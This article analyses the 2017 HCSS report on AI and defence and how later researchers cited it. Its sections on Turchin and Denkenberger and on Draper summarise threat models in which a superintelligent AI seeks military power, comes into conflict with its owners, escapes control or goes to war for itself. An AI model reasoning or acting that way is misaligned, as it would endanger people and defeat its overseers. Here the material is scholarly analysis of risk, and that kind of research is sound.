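# The influence of the 2017 HCSS report "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" on AI governance research

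## What the 2017 report argued

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, by Stephan De Spiegeleire, Matthijs Maas and Tim Sweijs, is a report on what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for the armed forces of small and medium-sized states, with the Netherlands as its main example. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, published it in May 2017. The Dutch Ministry of Defence helped to fund the research programme behind it, but the authors wrote that the views were theirs alone. De Spiegeleire had been writing since 2010 about what armed forces might become after the industrial age. Sweijs was his co-author on the HCSS strategic monitor, a yearly survey of the security environment. Maas later made a career in AI governance, the study of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

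De Spiegeleire and colleagues found the public literature on military AI small and "remarkably conventional". They observed that in health, education and finance, people expected AI to change what the work was about, whereas writers on defence mostly expected the same forces to fight the same kinds of enemy with better tools. Their main example was a 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a committee of civilian experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board held that autonomy had passed a tipping point, then looked in depth at protection, battlespace awareness, force application and logistics. De Spiegeleire and colleagues did not dispute most of its recommendations, but thought that the board had fitted a disruptive technology into the existing way of fighting. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political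 scientist Michael Horowitz also remarked on how little systematic academic work there was on AI and national security. This supports the HCSS report's claim that the literature was small, but the judgement that it was conventional was the report's own.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* states that its authors were neither AI specialists nor military professionals. Its chapters on AI therefore rely on other people's overviews, and it calls its central claim about defence an "intuition" and a "hunch". The authors considered their distance from the military partly an advantage, because it left them freer to question what armed forces are for.

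### Intelligence and the three tiers of AI

The report's argument starts from a definition of intelligence. The authors looked at a survey of more than 70 definitions, compiled by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and settled on a short one from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition covers people, animals and machines, and leaves open how a system works inside. For AI, the authors focused on how well a system acts, measured against an ideal of rational action, with human performance as a useful threshold.

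They then applied the definition to human history. *Homo sapiens* was slower and weaker than many of its rivals but came to dominate them through intelligence, partly by making weapons but mainly by learning to cooperate with strangers. If intelligence decided those contests, a new form of it could upset the balance of power again, and the decisive effects might lie outside combat. The analogy is loose, because competition between species over tens of thousands of years is weak evidence about what a defence ministry should buy. But it explains why the authors refused to treat AI as another weapons technology like stealth or precision-guided bombs.

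They sorted AI into three tiers, which they also regarded as successive generations:

- **Narrow AI** equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. Their examples included the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo and email spam filters.
- **General AI** meets the full range of human performance across any task.
- **Superintelligence** exceeds human intelligence across any task.

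For dates, the report used a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked four groups of researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. De Spiegeleire and colleagues pointed out that the first two dates fell within the period covered by long-term defence planning, and within the working life of expensive equipment that armed forces were then buying.

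"Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" said in its executive summary that most experts expected general AI by the middle of the century, and superintelligence fairly soon after. This was a firmer claim than the survey results justified. The mean date for a 50 per cent chance of general AI was 2081, four decades later than the median, which shows how widely the answers varied. The report also cited a review of 95 earlier predictions, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

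The report considered that the AI boom might end, as earlier ones had in the 1970s and late 1980s. It judged a lasting take-off more likely because large companies had put AI at the centre of their business, researchers shared their algorithms openly, data was growing fast and, most important in the report's view, the results were already visible in daily life. It also listed events that could change the pace. A "Sputnik event", meaning vivid proof that human-level AI was close, could set off a race between states. Public distrust, fed by job losses or surveillance, could slow development.

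### Four layers of defence and the option space

The other half of the framework divides defence into four nested circles. The armed forces are at the centre. The second circle is the defence organisation, meaning the ministry and the bodies that support the troops. The third includes every part of government with some responsibility for security. The outermost, which the report calls the defence and security ecosystem, includes the companies, researchers, citizens and friends abroad whom a state could mobilise. The report acknowledges that this ecosystem was still mostly a concept in 2017. It bases the idea on platform companies such as Airbnb and Uber, which create value by connecting outsiders. A defence ministry might likewise support app developers, or farmers and mothers with smartphones in a fragile region, who could warn of violence or help to calm it.

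Crossing the tiers of AI with the layers of defence produces what the authors called the option space, a table of places where a state could invest or act. Slightly shortened, its entries are these:

| | Narrow AI | General AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Monitor the frontrunners and buy opportunistically | Review how robust the current force structure is | – |
| Ministry of Defence | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities | – |
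| Whole of government | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities | Catalyse dialogue with all stakeholders |
| Ecosystem | Explore new niches | Explore new niches | Existential challenges and opportunities: fundamental rethink of defence |

"Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" said that most of the literature dealt only with narrow AI for the armed forces. This was also the only area where the report advised smaller states to hold back, because of the cost. Weapons had become more expensive for decades, and secrecy and a shortage of suppliers kept prices high. The Pentagon had asked for 12 to 15 billion dollars in its 2017 budget for war games and demonstrations of new technology, including autonomous weapons. American systems would be expensive, but would probably still be better value for a small European state than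 anything it could develop alone. The report therefore advised such states to watch the leading states, let them pay for the research and buy when a good opportunity came, which works only if larger allies are willing to sell.

In its entry on general AI and the armed forces, "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" uses the forecast to argue that planners should ask now whether their forces would still be effective when general AI arrives. A warship or fighter ordered in 2017 could still be in service by then.

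The authors expected civilian software to take over much of the ministry's recruitment, procurement and stock-keeping, and eventually some policy analysis, with the loss of jobs. They also hoped that learning algorithms would expose connections across government that separate departments miss. For instance, an official who protects European farmers against imports may not know how the policy affects young people in North Africa, or how that in turn affects European security. They were less sure that politicians would act on such findings.

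*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* described the ecosystem as the most promising area for AI, especially for prevention (acting on a conflict before it turns violent) and resilience (strengthening a society's own resistance to violence). A small state that cannot build a sixth-generation fighter can still apply open-source learning algorithms to the early signs of a conflict. Because the strongest AI research was in companies, the report argued that a privileged relationship with Google or Microsoft would do more for security than anything defence organisations were then pursuing. It also suggested that the public would probably accept AI for prevention more readily than lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. These were expectations, and the report gave no cost for prevention that a ministry could compare with the cost of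 weapons.

"Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" predicted that the line between military and civilian technology would blur as AI moved from narrow towards general. Sensors and algorithms that doctors use to predict disease, for example, might also serve security purposes. The report expected this to save money and to require public consent.

### One use case in the table

"Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" described twelve uses of AI. Most were close to existing military work, such as cyber defence, target recognition, handing a mission from one unit to the next, and evacuating the wounded. Its authors placed their hopes in the last two, conflict prevention and societal resilience. They illustrated prevention with the Redirect Method, a programme by Jigsaw, a Google-owned technology incubator.

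Jigsaw worked out which words and phrases people drawn to the Islamic State (ISIS) tended to search for and placed advertisements beside the results. The advertisements led to Arabic and English YouTube channels of existing videos that might change a viewer's mind, including testimony from former extremists and imams who condemned the group. In a pilot of about two months, the channels drew more than 300,000 people. Searchers clicked on the advertisements three or four times as often as in a typical campaign.

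Jigsaw's programme falls under narrow AI in the ecosystem layer of the report's option space, where the entry is "explore new niches". The company uses ordinary search advertising to target individuals who have not yet joined a war. A state that met the same threat with narrow AI in the armed forces layer would buy better ways to find and strike fighters once they had joined. The report argued that defence organisations should encourage and help programmes like Jigsaw's without commanding them.

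The pilot measured clicks and viewing time, which do not show that anyone gave up on ISIS. In their conclusion, the authors claimed only that some potential recruits had at least looked at opposing videos, but in the same passage they called Jigsaw "arguably" more effective than the armed forces had been. They were uneasy about a private company doing this work unsupervised and asked whether a public custodian should oversee it.

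### Recommendations and governance

Both the executive summary and the conclusion end with seven recommendations to small and medium-sized defence organisations:

1. Think about AI from the security objectives that the state wants to reach, and not from its present structures, capabilities and partnerships.
2. List, in order of priority, the AI applications that existing organisations could adopt quickly, and find an "agent of change" to try them out, especially for prevention and resilience.
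3. Start a dialogue across the ecosystem on the opportunities and challenges of AI, including its legal, ethical and privacy aspects.
4. Design a portfolio of capabilities, partnerships, concepts and policies that concentrates on the lower rows of the option space.
5. Keep up with the field, and engage the whole ecosystem in doing so.
6. Give promising options that have no advocates inside the defence organisation a chance against costly programmes with powerful backers.
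7. Start thinking about superintelligence, and engage with the community already looking for practical options. This might also open new ways to engage with China and Russia.

Later authors quoted the seventh recommendation. It is modest, since it sets no budget, creates no office and proposes no rule or treaty, and its remark about China and Russia is in brackets. It rests on the analogy from human history that a cognitively superior species had displaced stronger ones, so the arrival of something cognitively superior to humans called for extraordinary care. "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" agreed with analysts who expected major and perhaps existential threats from superintelligence. Unusually, it put the subject on the agenda of defence ministries, alongside procurement and staffing.

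"Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" proposed the Asilomar principles as a starting point for the wider discussion of law and ethics, and reprinted them in an appendix. AI researchers and others had agreed on these 23 short statements at a conference on beneficial AI. Several bear directly on defence: states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict control, and developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, not for one state. The last principle is hard to reconcile with a defence ministry's task of protecting one state, and the report did not explain how a ministry could follow it.

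"Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense" comes closest to the problem of controlling advanced AI when it imagines governments joining forces "behind the flag of homo sapiens" to do so, even while building up AI of their own. According to the executive summary, small and medium-sized powers "may actually be well positioned" to take the initiative, but the conclusion leaves open whether a big or a small country is more likely to do so. The report therefore suggests that small states could lead on AI control but offers little argument for the idea, and neither passage explains what advantage they would have.

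The conclusion goes further on oversight. The authors doubted that governments, as inventions of the industrial age, could keep pace with AI, or that companies would protect the public's interests over their own. They suggested that new institutions might have to emerge, as the nation-state once had, and that defence organisations could help start that discussion without running whatever came of it. They did not say what the new institutions would look like.

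The summary on HCSS's page for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* makes a stronger claim about superintelligence than the report does. According to the summary, many experts place superintelligence itself "firmly" within the planning horizons of defence organisations. The page also links to an interview that De Spiegeleire and Sweijs gave to the Dutch broadcaster NOS about AI and worries over "killer robots", a debate they had hoped to move attention away from.

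### Two contemporaries

Four months before the HCSS report, Cummings (2017) was much more sceptical of the technology in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. Cummings described recent advances as "evolutionary and not revolutionary", and ranked tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Computers do well at skills with constant feedback, such as holding an aircraft steady, and fairly well at following rules, but badly where no rule quite fits. Cummings called learning algorithms "brittle" because they could fail on a scene only slightly different from their training data, and concluded that a drone could not recognise one particular person and be sure of killing nobody else.

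The two works disagree most clearly on image recognition. Cummings cited studies from 2012 and 2014 in which programs identified objects with 15.8 per cent accuracy among some 22,000 categories and 60 to 70 per cent among 1,000. De Spiegeleire and colleagues cited Microsoft's 2015 win in an image-recognition contest as evidence that machines could now exceed human performance. Both recognised that commercial firms had overtaken the defence industry. Cummings feared that defence companies would field weapons they could not test properly because they lacked good engineers, and thought a ban might be impractical when equivalent technology was on sale commercially. De Spiegeleire and colleagues instead saw an opportunity for small states, which could adopt the commercial firms' technology.

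In July 2017, two months after the HCSS report, Allen and Chan wrote about US policy in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, for Harvard's Belfer Center. They drew lessons from nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, and set three policy goals: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk. In their abstract, which the Center for a New American Security reposted as CNAS (2018), they complained, much as the HCSS report had, that many of the most transformative applications of AI had "not yet been addressed". A country like the Netherlands could not achieve that kind of technological leadership, which is why HCSS looked for niches instead. Both works express concern about catastrophic risk, so a later writer who urged defence officials to take it seriously could have found the idea in either. The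 option space and the advice to small states point more specifically to HCSS.

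## How other authors cited the report

At least three works by outside authors cite the 2017 report: a 2018 book chapter on why advanced AI might become a military force, a 2020 paper proposing a world peace treaty, and a 2024 survey of hard problems in AI. In the passages that cite the report, none of them applies the option space or the advice that small states should let larger allies pay for advanced weapons, two ideas that would be easy to trace to De Spiegeleire and colleagues. One passage contains the words "option space", but only in a quotation that the author does not explain. A citation alone shows only that an author knew of the report. Influence also depends on what the author took from it, whether the report supports that use, and whether the argument would change without it.

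### Military AI as a convergent goal

*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger's chapter in a collection on AI safety edited by Roman Yampolskiy, makes the fullest use of the report. It builds on Stephen Omohundro's 2008 idea that AI systems with very different final goals would still develop some of the same intermediate goals, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Turchin and Denkenberger add military power to the list. They argue that an AI whose goals extend over the whole Earth will come into conflict with its owners, states, other teams building AI, and the AIs those teams produce. It will need some way to defeat or deter them, even if its final goal is to help people. They define militarisation broadly enough to include hacking a rival laboratory, as the creation of "instruments able to kill the opponent or change his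 will without negotiations", together with strategies for winning a contest for world power.

The argument depends on how quickly one system pulls ahead. If the first superintelligence is far stronger than everything else, it may win without anything that looks like a war. Turchin and Denkenberger think a close race is also possible. They calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times over a year, the second success would typically come about eight hours after the first, although they concede that most existing teams work on narrow AI. In such a close race, each AI would have a reason to arm itself against the others.

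Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that works with its owners has an advantage over one that must first escape from them. An AI that rebels early makes enemies early, and has to hide while it is trying to improve itself. They argue that military owners are the most likely to help an AI gain power over the outside world, so military projects would tend to win the race. They also describe a tendency from the other side, in which defence organisations gradually turn into AI systems, and conclude that "both tendencies will meet".

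This prediction about defence organisations is the part of the chapter closest to the HCSS report's subject, but Turchin and Denkenberger cite the report there, alongside a 2015 *Financial Times* article, only for the premise that armies already accept AI in the form of drones. They give no source for the next step, in which narrow AI takes over strategic planning, logistics, targeting and relations with political planners. De Spiegeleire and colleagues would have supported some of this step, since they expected software to do much of a ministry's administration and eventually some policy analysis. The convergence, however, is Turchin and Denkenberger's own prediction. De Spiegeleire and colleagues hoped that defence organisations would instead move towards preventing conflicts with the help of companies and citizens.

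In the chapter's introduction, Turchin and Denkenberger call the report "a large review article" and write that it showed AI affecting strategic planning and military organisation as well as drones. This describes its range fairly, but the report also ends with seven recommendations to defence ministries, which is unusual for a review article. They also write that it showed that "national defense evolves in the direction of superintelligent AI", which overstates its findings. De Spiegeleire and colleagues urged defence organisations to think about superintelligence but did not show that those organisations were evolving towards it. The report's option space has no entry for superintelligence in the armed forces or the ministry.

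The introduction also quotes the report's claim that intelligence has helped to decide contests of will throughout history. The quotation is accurate and suits the chapter, because both works treat superior intelligence as a source of power that need not take the form of better weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger use something close to the report's central reasoning only here, and they do not build on it. They draw on Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence to explain why an AI would seek power, and mainly on Carl von Clausewitz and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn for their account of war.

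Turchin and Denkenberger misread the report more plainly when they discuss how military AI could fail. They write that De Spiegeleire and colleagues had shown military AI to consist of several layers, with lethal autonomous weapons "on the lowest level". The report's four layers are layers of defence, running outwards from the armed forces to the wider ecosystem of companies and citizens, and do not rank kinds of military AI. Autonomous weapons would belong with the armed forces, at the centre of the report's circles and in the top row of its option space. Turchin and Denkenberger may have confused the layers with the report's three tiers of AI. "Lowest" makes more sense as a reference to those tiers, since a weapon that selects its own targets needs only narrow AI.

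The misreading matters little to their conclusion. They want to show that autonomous weapons may be the safest part of military AI, and go on to list five functions that worry them more:

- strategic planning for war;
- direct control of all the units in a country's defence system;
- nuclear deterrence, including early warning and automatic retaliation;
- the design and manufacture of new weapons;
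- cyberweapons.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that each could cause a global catastrophe without any AI improving itself. For example, an early-warning system might raise a false alarm that people struggle to recognise as one, or two military AIs might escalate against each other within minutes, as trading programs may have done in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Their argument does not depend on the HCSS layers. Both teams wanted to move the debate beyond "killer robots", De Spiegeleire and colleagues towards new ways of keeping the peace and Turchin and Denkenberger towards larger dangers.

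Turchin and Denkenberger could have made their argument without the report, using the newspaper article for the point about drones. Their chapter is still good evidence that the report reached people who study global catastrophic risk early on. They listed 4 November 2017 as the retrieval date for some of their other sources, less than six months after HCSS published the report, and Denkenberger was affiliated with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They also complained that research on autonomous weapons and research on superintelligence had developed separately, and they hoped to connect the two, so a defence report with a column for superintelligence was an obvious source for them.

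### The seventh recommendation as evidence

Draper (2020) gives the report a more prominent place. *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* opens with the claim that "the international defence community" was starting to take the national security risk of general AI seriously. As evidence, Draper quotes the report's seventh recommendation in full, including its remark about China and Russia, and cites the page number. Turchin and Denkenberger did not use that passage, so Draper probably found it in the report itself.

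Draper describes two ways a superintelligence could be involved in war. A state might use it to seek world domination, or it might go to war on its own behalf. Draper expects that the first could lead to the second. Draper proposes a treaty that would formally end the declaration of war, seek to end existing wars between and within states, and discourage a pre-emptive attack on a country close to building a superintelligence. The treaty is also meant to constrain the superintelligence itself. Draper hopes that states will adopt it around the time of a breakthrough in fusion energy, which Draper expects between about 2025 and 2035. The precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal to put atomic energy under United Nations control. Draper acknowledges that the treaty could not deal with non-state groups.

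One think-tank report cannot show what the international defence community believes, especially when its authors were not military professionals and spoke only for themselves. A bigger problem is that De Spiegeleire and colleagues advised defence organisations to "start thinking" about superintelligence, which suggests that most of them had not yet done so. They also complained that writers on defence dealt almost entirely with narrow AI for the armed forces. Their report is therefore better evidence that the defence community was neglecting superintelligence in 2017 than that it had begun to take the subject seriously. A recommendation from 2017 also cannot show what ministries had done about the subject by 2020.

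Most of Draper's other evidence has little to do with general AI or superintelligence. Draper quotes the 2019 interim report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned about China and the loss of American technological leadership. The paper also mentions Russia's plan to obtain 30 per cent of its combat power from remote-controlled and AI-enabled platforms by 2030. These examples show that large states took military AI seriously. Draper also quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, on the "great common threat" that people might recognise in the technologies they were creating. This is better evidence, and Danzig had at least held high office in a defence department, but he too was only one person.

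The sentence introducing the quotation is about general AI, which Draper defines as AI at or above the human level, but the recommendation mentions only superintelligence. De Spiegeleire and colleagues distinguished between the two. The mismatch matters little because Draper soon switches to "superintelligence" for the rest of the argument.

Draper takes the reason defence officials should care from Horowitz, who had considered whether general AI might "lock in" one country's economic or military supremacy and so end the competition. This reason differs from the HCSS analogy with early humans. Draper takes the account of how a superintelligence might escape control from Bostrom, and the definition of militarisation from Turchin and Denkenberger. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that definition themselves, so the HCSS report did not indirectly shape Draper's paper through it.

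Draper uses the quotation as opening evidence, but the reasoning about war and the case for a treaty don't depend on it. The recommendation suggests that superintelligence might open new ways to engage with China and Russia, which would have suited the case for a peace treaty well. Draper quotes this suggestion without comment, and in the next lines relies on Danzig for the hope that a shared danger could bring countries together.

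A journal version, *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022), appeared in *AI & Society* under almost the same title, with Elias Carayannis added as first author. It stated the danger more firmly. In the 2020 abstract, a superintelligence emerging in a world where war is normal "may constitute" a catastrophic existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. In the journal abstract, it "constitutes" one. The two versions present the same proposal, so they are best treated as a single case of possible influence.

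### A reference for military uses

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) makes much less use of the HCSS report. The paper reviews research on ten problems chosen by AI2050, a programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, as ones that people would have to solve for AI to have benefited society by 2050. The eighth problem is the geopolitical disruption that AI may cause. In its additional material on this problem, the paper cites the HCSS report as one of three references for the statement that AI systems have "a range of potential applications in militaries and national security".

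The report supports that sentence, as would almost any other work on military AI. Leech and colleagues cite it in an electronic supplement, and it is not among the 608 entries in the main article's bibliography. Elsewhere in the supplement, they cite a 2020 article by Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp for a specific proposal, the creation of centralised international agencies to coordinate AI policy. In this survey, at least, Maas's later work contributes more to the discussion of governance than the 2017 report does.

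The citation's independence is also uncertain. Leech and colleagues did not work on the HCSS report, but they thank Maas, among 21 named people, for comments and suggestions. Their entry for the report has an access date of 19 May 2017, in the month the report was published and almost five years before AI2050 launched. Most of the dated entries in the bibliography are from 2022 or later, so the reference probably came from an older collection, which could have been Maas's. However, several other entries on military AI and international security also have access dates from before the project, so they may all have come from another researcher who followed the field. If Maas did supply the reference, it would be better evidence of his part in the survey than of the report's reputation among people who did not know him.

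### A reading list without the report

Zwetsloot's *Syllabus* (2018) on artificial intelligence and international security does not mention the HCSS report anywhere in its 19 pages. Remco Zwetsloot, a well-connected researcher, compiled this reading list for newcomers a year after the report came out, following a two-week research course he ran at Yale in May 2018. It opens with nine core readings, including work by Horowitz, Danzig and Bostrom, then covers national AI strategies, arms control, technology races, and comparisons with nuclear, cyber and biological technology.

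Zwetsloot thanks Maas, Miles Brundage, Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung for recommendations and feedback. Maas co-wrote the report, so he could have suggested it, but nothing shows whether he did. The field was also small at the time. Zwetsloot remarks that there had not been much thinking about arms control and AI together, and that little research existed on whether countries were really in an AI race. Given how little had been written, the omission makes it unlikely that people in this circle considered the report essential reading.

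A difference in subject may partly explain this. The syllabus concentrates on arms control and rivalry, mainly between large powers, while the HCSS report advises small states on where to put their money and attention. Zwetsloot says that the list somewhat neglects domestic industrial policy and long-term international governance. It does include a short section on European strategies, for which Zwetsloot chose a French report and work by the European Commission's expert group on AI. For superintelligence, it assigns three chapters of Bostrom's book, one of the main works behind the debate, so readers had less need of a defence report that introduced the subject to ministries.

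Allen and Chan's report for the Belfer Center is a useful comparison because it came out only two months after the HCSS report and all four works cite it.

| Work | Use of the HCSS report | Use of Allen and Chan |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Background on AI in defence, in three places | A sign that civilian AI and the US military might merge |
| Draper | Evidence that the defence community was taking general AI seriously | A proposal to study which uses of AI treaties should restrict |
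| Leech and colleagues | One of three references for military uses | Another of the same three references |
| Zwetsloot | None | First of the nine core readings |

Turchin and Denkenberger give more weight to the HCSS report than to Allen and Chan's. Draper gives more weight to Allen and Chan's, because they had recommended that US government departments study possible treaties, and Draper's argument presents the peace treaty as an alternative to their arms-control approach. Zwetsloot's list puts Allen and Chan's report first, which suggests that it was the more common introduction to the field, at least for readers concerned with American policy.

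### Counting the citations

Four works cannot show how often researchers have cited the HCSS report. A citation count from a scholarly index would give a better idea of its reach, but it would need a date because such counts change. To measure independent influence, the count would have to exclude citations by De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs. Repeated mentions in one work should count once, so Turchin and Denkenberger supply one citation, not three. A preprint and its journal version should also count once if both cite the report, or the peace treaty proposal would be counted twice.

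Citation counts for the report can be too low because references to it vary. Turchin and Denkenberger list the title with the British spelling "defence" and without the subtitle, while Leech and colleagues give the full title with the American spelling. An index may count such entries as different works, and could do the same if a reference list put Maas first and De Spiegeleire last. A careful searcher would therefore look under all three surnames and merge the results. They would also check supplements, because the 2024 survey lists the report there and not in its main bibliography.

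## Maas's research on military AI at Copenhagen and Cambridge

Matthijs Maas went on to specialise in AI governance, so his later papers are another place to look for the report's ideas. The *Matthijs Maas* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge lists work at HCSS and the Dutch embassy in Beirut, a master's degree in international relations from Edinburgh and a doctorate in law from the University of Copenhagen. He joined CSER as a research associate after Copenhagen.

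In an undated interview with CSER, Maas traced his interest in technological catastrophe to about 2013, when he was a student in Edinburgh and read Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, a study of near-accidents in Cold War nuclear forces. In 2014, while he was working at a Dutch strategy think tank, evidently HCSS, a workshop by a CSER researcher introduced him to other extreme risks. Over the next few years he worked in diplomacy and consulting, and assisted researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Denkenberger was affiliated with the same institute, so Maas may have told him about the 2017 report, but there is no evidence that he did.

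In 2016 Maas gave a student talk at a CSER conference on the lessons of nuclear non-proliferation for AI arms control. There he met Hin-Yan Liu, who became his doctoral supervisor at Copenhagen. Maas was therefore working on AI arms control before HCSS published its report in May 2017. He submitted his thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, in September 2020 and presented it in April 2021. He probably joined CSER in October 2020, since he told CSER during the pandemic that he had joined "last October".

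Maas did not mention the 2017 report in the interview. He warned that any account of his path was a story pieced together afterwards, so the omission is only weak evidence that the report mattered little to him. His papers are better evidence because they show what he cited and why.

### Normal accidents

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, applied an older theory of industrial disasters to AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He held that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because of how they are built, however careful their operators are. Such systems have two properties:

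- They are complex. Their many parts interact in ways that operators cannot observe directly, and have to infer from how the whole system behaves.
- They are tightly coupled. There is no slack between the parts, so a fault in one quickly affects the next.

A "normal" accident need not be frequent. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), who cite Maas's paper in their discussion of AI, explain that most normal accidents have several trivial causes, each harmless alone but common enough that they will eventually coincide. Maas's main historical example was the American nuclear force in the Cold War, which linked warning satellites, airborne bombers and command centres so closely that small faults could set off major false alarms.

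Maas argued that many AI systems, even narrow ones, have both properties. Ordinary software already contains an estimated 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Machine learning adds networks whose behaviour nobody can formally verify, and tests cannot cover every situation the networks will meet. Operators may not recognise a near miss, so they lose the chance to learn from it. AI systems in financial trading, cyberspace or battle also act so fast that a human supervisor may be unable to stop an error in time.

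Adding safety devices can make this worse. A sensor or automatic cut-off is another part that can fail, and it can encourage operators to trust the system too much. In the 2003 Iraq war, faulty identification equipment led semi-autonomous Patriot air defences to shoot down friendly aircraft. Maas used the case to show that operators who are nominally in control can approve a machine's mistaken request out of habit.

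Maas allowed for exceptions in civilian uses of AI. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be biased, but courts act slowly enough for someone to check its advice. Hospitals and transport companies also have a common interest in safety, which gives them a reason to share what they learn. Neither protection exists in war, where data is unreliable, enemies try to deceive each other's systems, and speed is an advantage. Maas used the analyst Paul Scharre's term "flash war" for the sudden escalation between military systems that Turchin and Denkenberger also feared.

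For regulators, the main lesson was that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough. At worst it gives errors another way in, and at best it may only provide someone to blame, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Maas suggested that regulators should also:

- reduce the coupling or the opacity of AI systems;
- limit a system's speed or autonomy outside the setting it was designed for;
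- encourage organisations to share reports of incidents;
- promote variety among deployed systems, so that one fault does not affect them all;
- support research on AI safety and on explaining AI decisions.

Maas called these proposals "largely speculative". They are also hardest to apply where he thought the danger was greatest, because an army that slows its system down gives up one of the main reasons for having it. His case for expecting accidents is stronger because it rests on features that many AI systems have, although he did not estimate how often they would happen or how serious they would be.

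The paper cites the 2017 report once. Maas mentions lethal autonomous weapons "amongst a host of other emerging AI battlefield applications" and cites the report for the others. The sentence is in a survey of deliberate uses of AI, before the argument about accidents, and that argument does not depend on it.

The paper's introduction shares more with the report than this citation suggests. Both use Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI researchers and Microsoft's win in the 2015 image-recognition contest. Maas consulted some of the paper's online sources in February and March 2017, shortly before HCSS published the report, so he may have reused reading from that project. But he used this material only to show that AI was advancing and that armed forces were interested in it. He took the theory of accidents from Perrow and Sagan, and much of its military application from Scharre.

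### Three lessons from nuclear weapons

In another conference paper from the same year, *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control*, Maas (2018) challenged the beliefs that AI arms races are inevitable and that states will ignore calls for restraint that conflict with their interests. Maas (2019) developed those two lessons and added the argument about normal accidents as a third in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, published in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*. The University of Copenhagen's research database lists 58 citations for the article in Scopus, an index of academic publications.

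The article's most hopeful lesson is that norms can slow or reverse a weapon's spread once states build them into treaties and institutions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its weapons, and Ukraine gave up those it inherited from the Soviet Union. This record shows that the spread of a powerful weapon is not inevitable, but it is less clear how much of the restraint was due to norms. Sagan, whose work on proliferation Maas cites, treated norms as one of three explanations for states' nuclear choices, along with national security and domestic politics.

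Maas also argued that organised groups of experts can bring about arms control. Political scientists call these groups "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and whose advice governments respect. His sources include Emanuel Adler's history of the American strategists who developed the idea of nuclear arms control around 1960. Their ideas spread to the Soviet Union and helped produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, from which the United States later withdrew.

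*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar case and also cites Adler. However, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's later book, observes that small groups of like-minded experts may settle norms in ways that fragment the wider system of rules.

Many campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but Maas argued that such assurances are largely inadequate because many military AI systems will remain prone to normal accidents. He cited a 1969 account of an accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, where a bomber broke up in flight in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to the account, a single switch prevented one of them from exploding. Nobody had decided to use the bomb, so human control over that decision offered no protection.

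This complicates the article's other two lessons. Even if experts and campaigners made human control an international norm and states complied, the accidents would continue. A treaty would also have to cover the design and testing of systems and where states may use them, which are harder to inspect than whether a person gives the order to fire.

In his paper on accidents, Maas called AI and nuclear weapons profoundly different technologies that share some operational features, such as complexity and tight coupling. The comparison therefore works best for accidents. It is weaker for treaties because nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, while military AI is a broad family of techniques, many of them developed by private companies.

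Verification is a particular problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but finds no existing research that closely examines their lessons for AI. According to McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, some researchers welcome the comparison with nuclear arms control as an aid to understanding strategic competition, while others consider it a distraction from AI's unique features.

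The 2017 report is one of about a hundred works in the article's reference list, and none of the three lessons depends on it. The first lesson draws on the literature on proliferation, the second on Adler and the political scientist Peter Haas, and the third on Perrow and Sagan. HCSS had made no comparable study of arms control, and its advice to small states about which AI to buy would not have helped Maas judge whether a treaty could work.

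### Swarms of autonomous weapons

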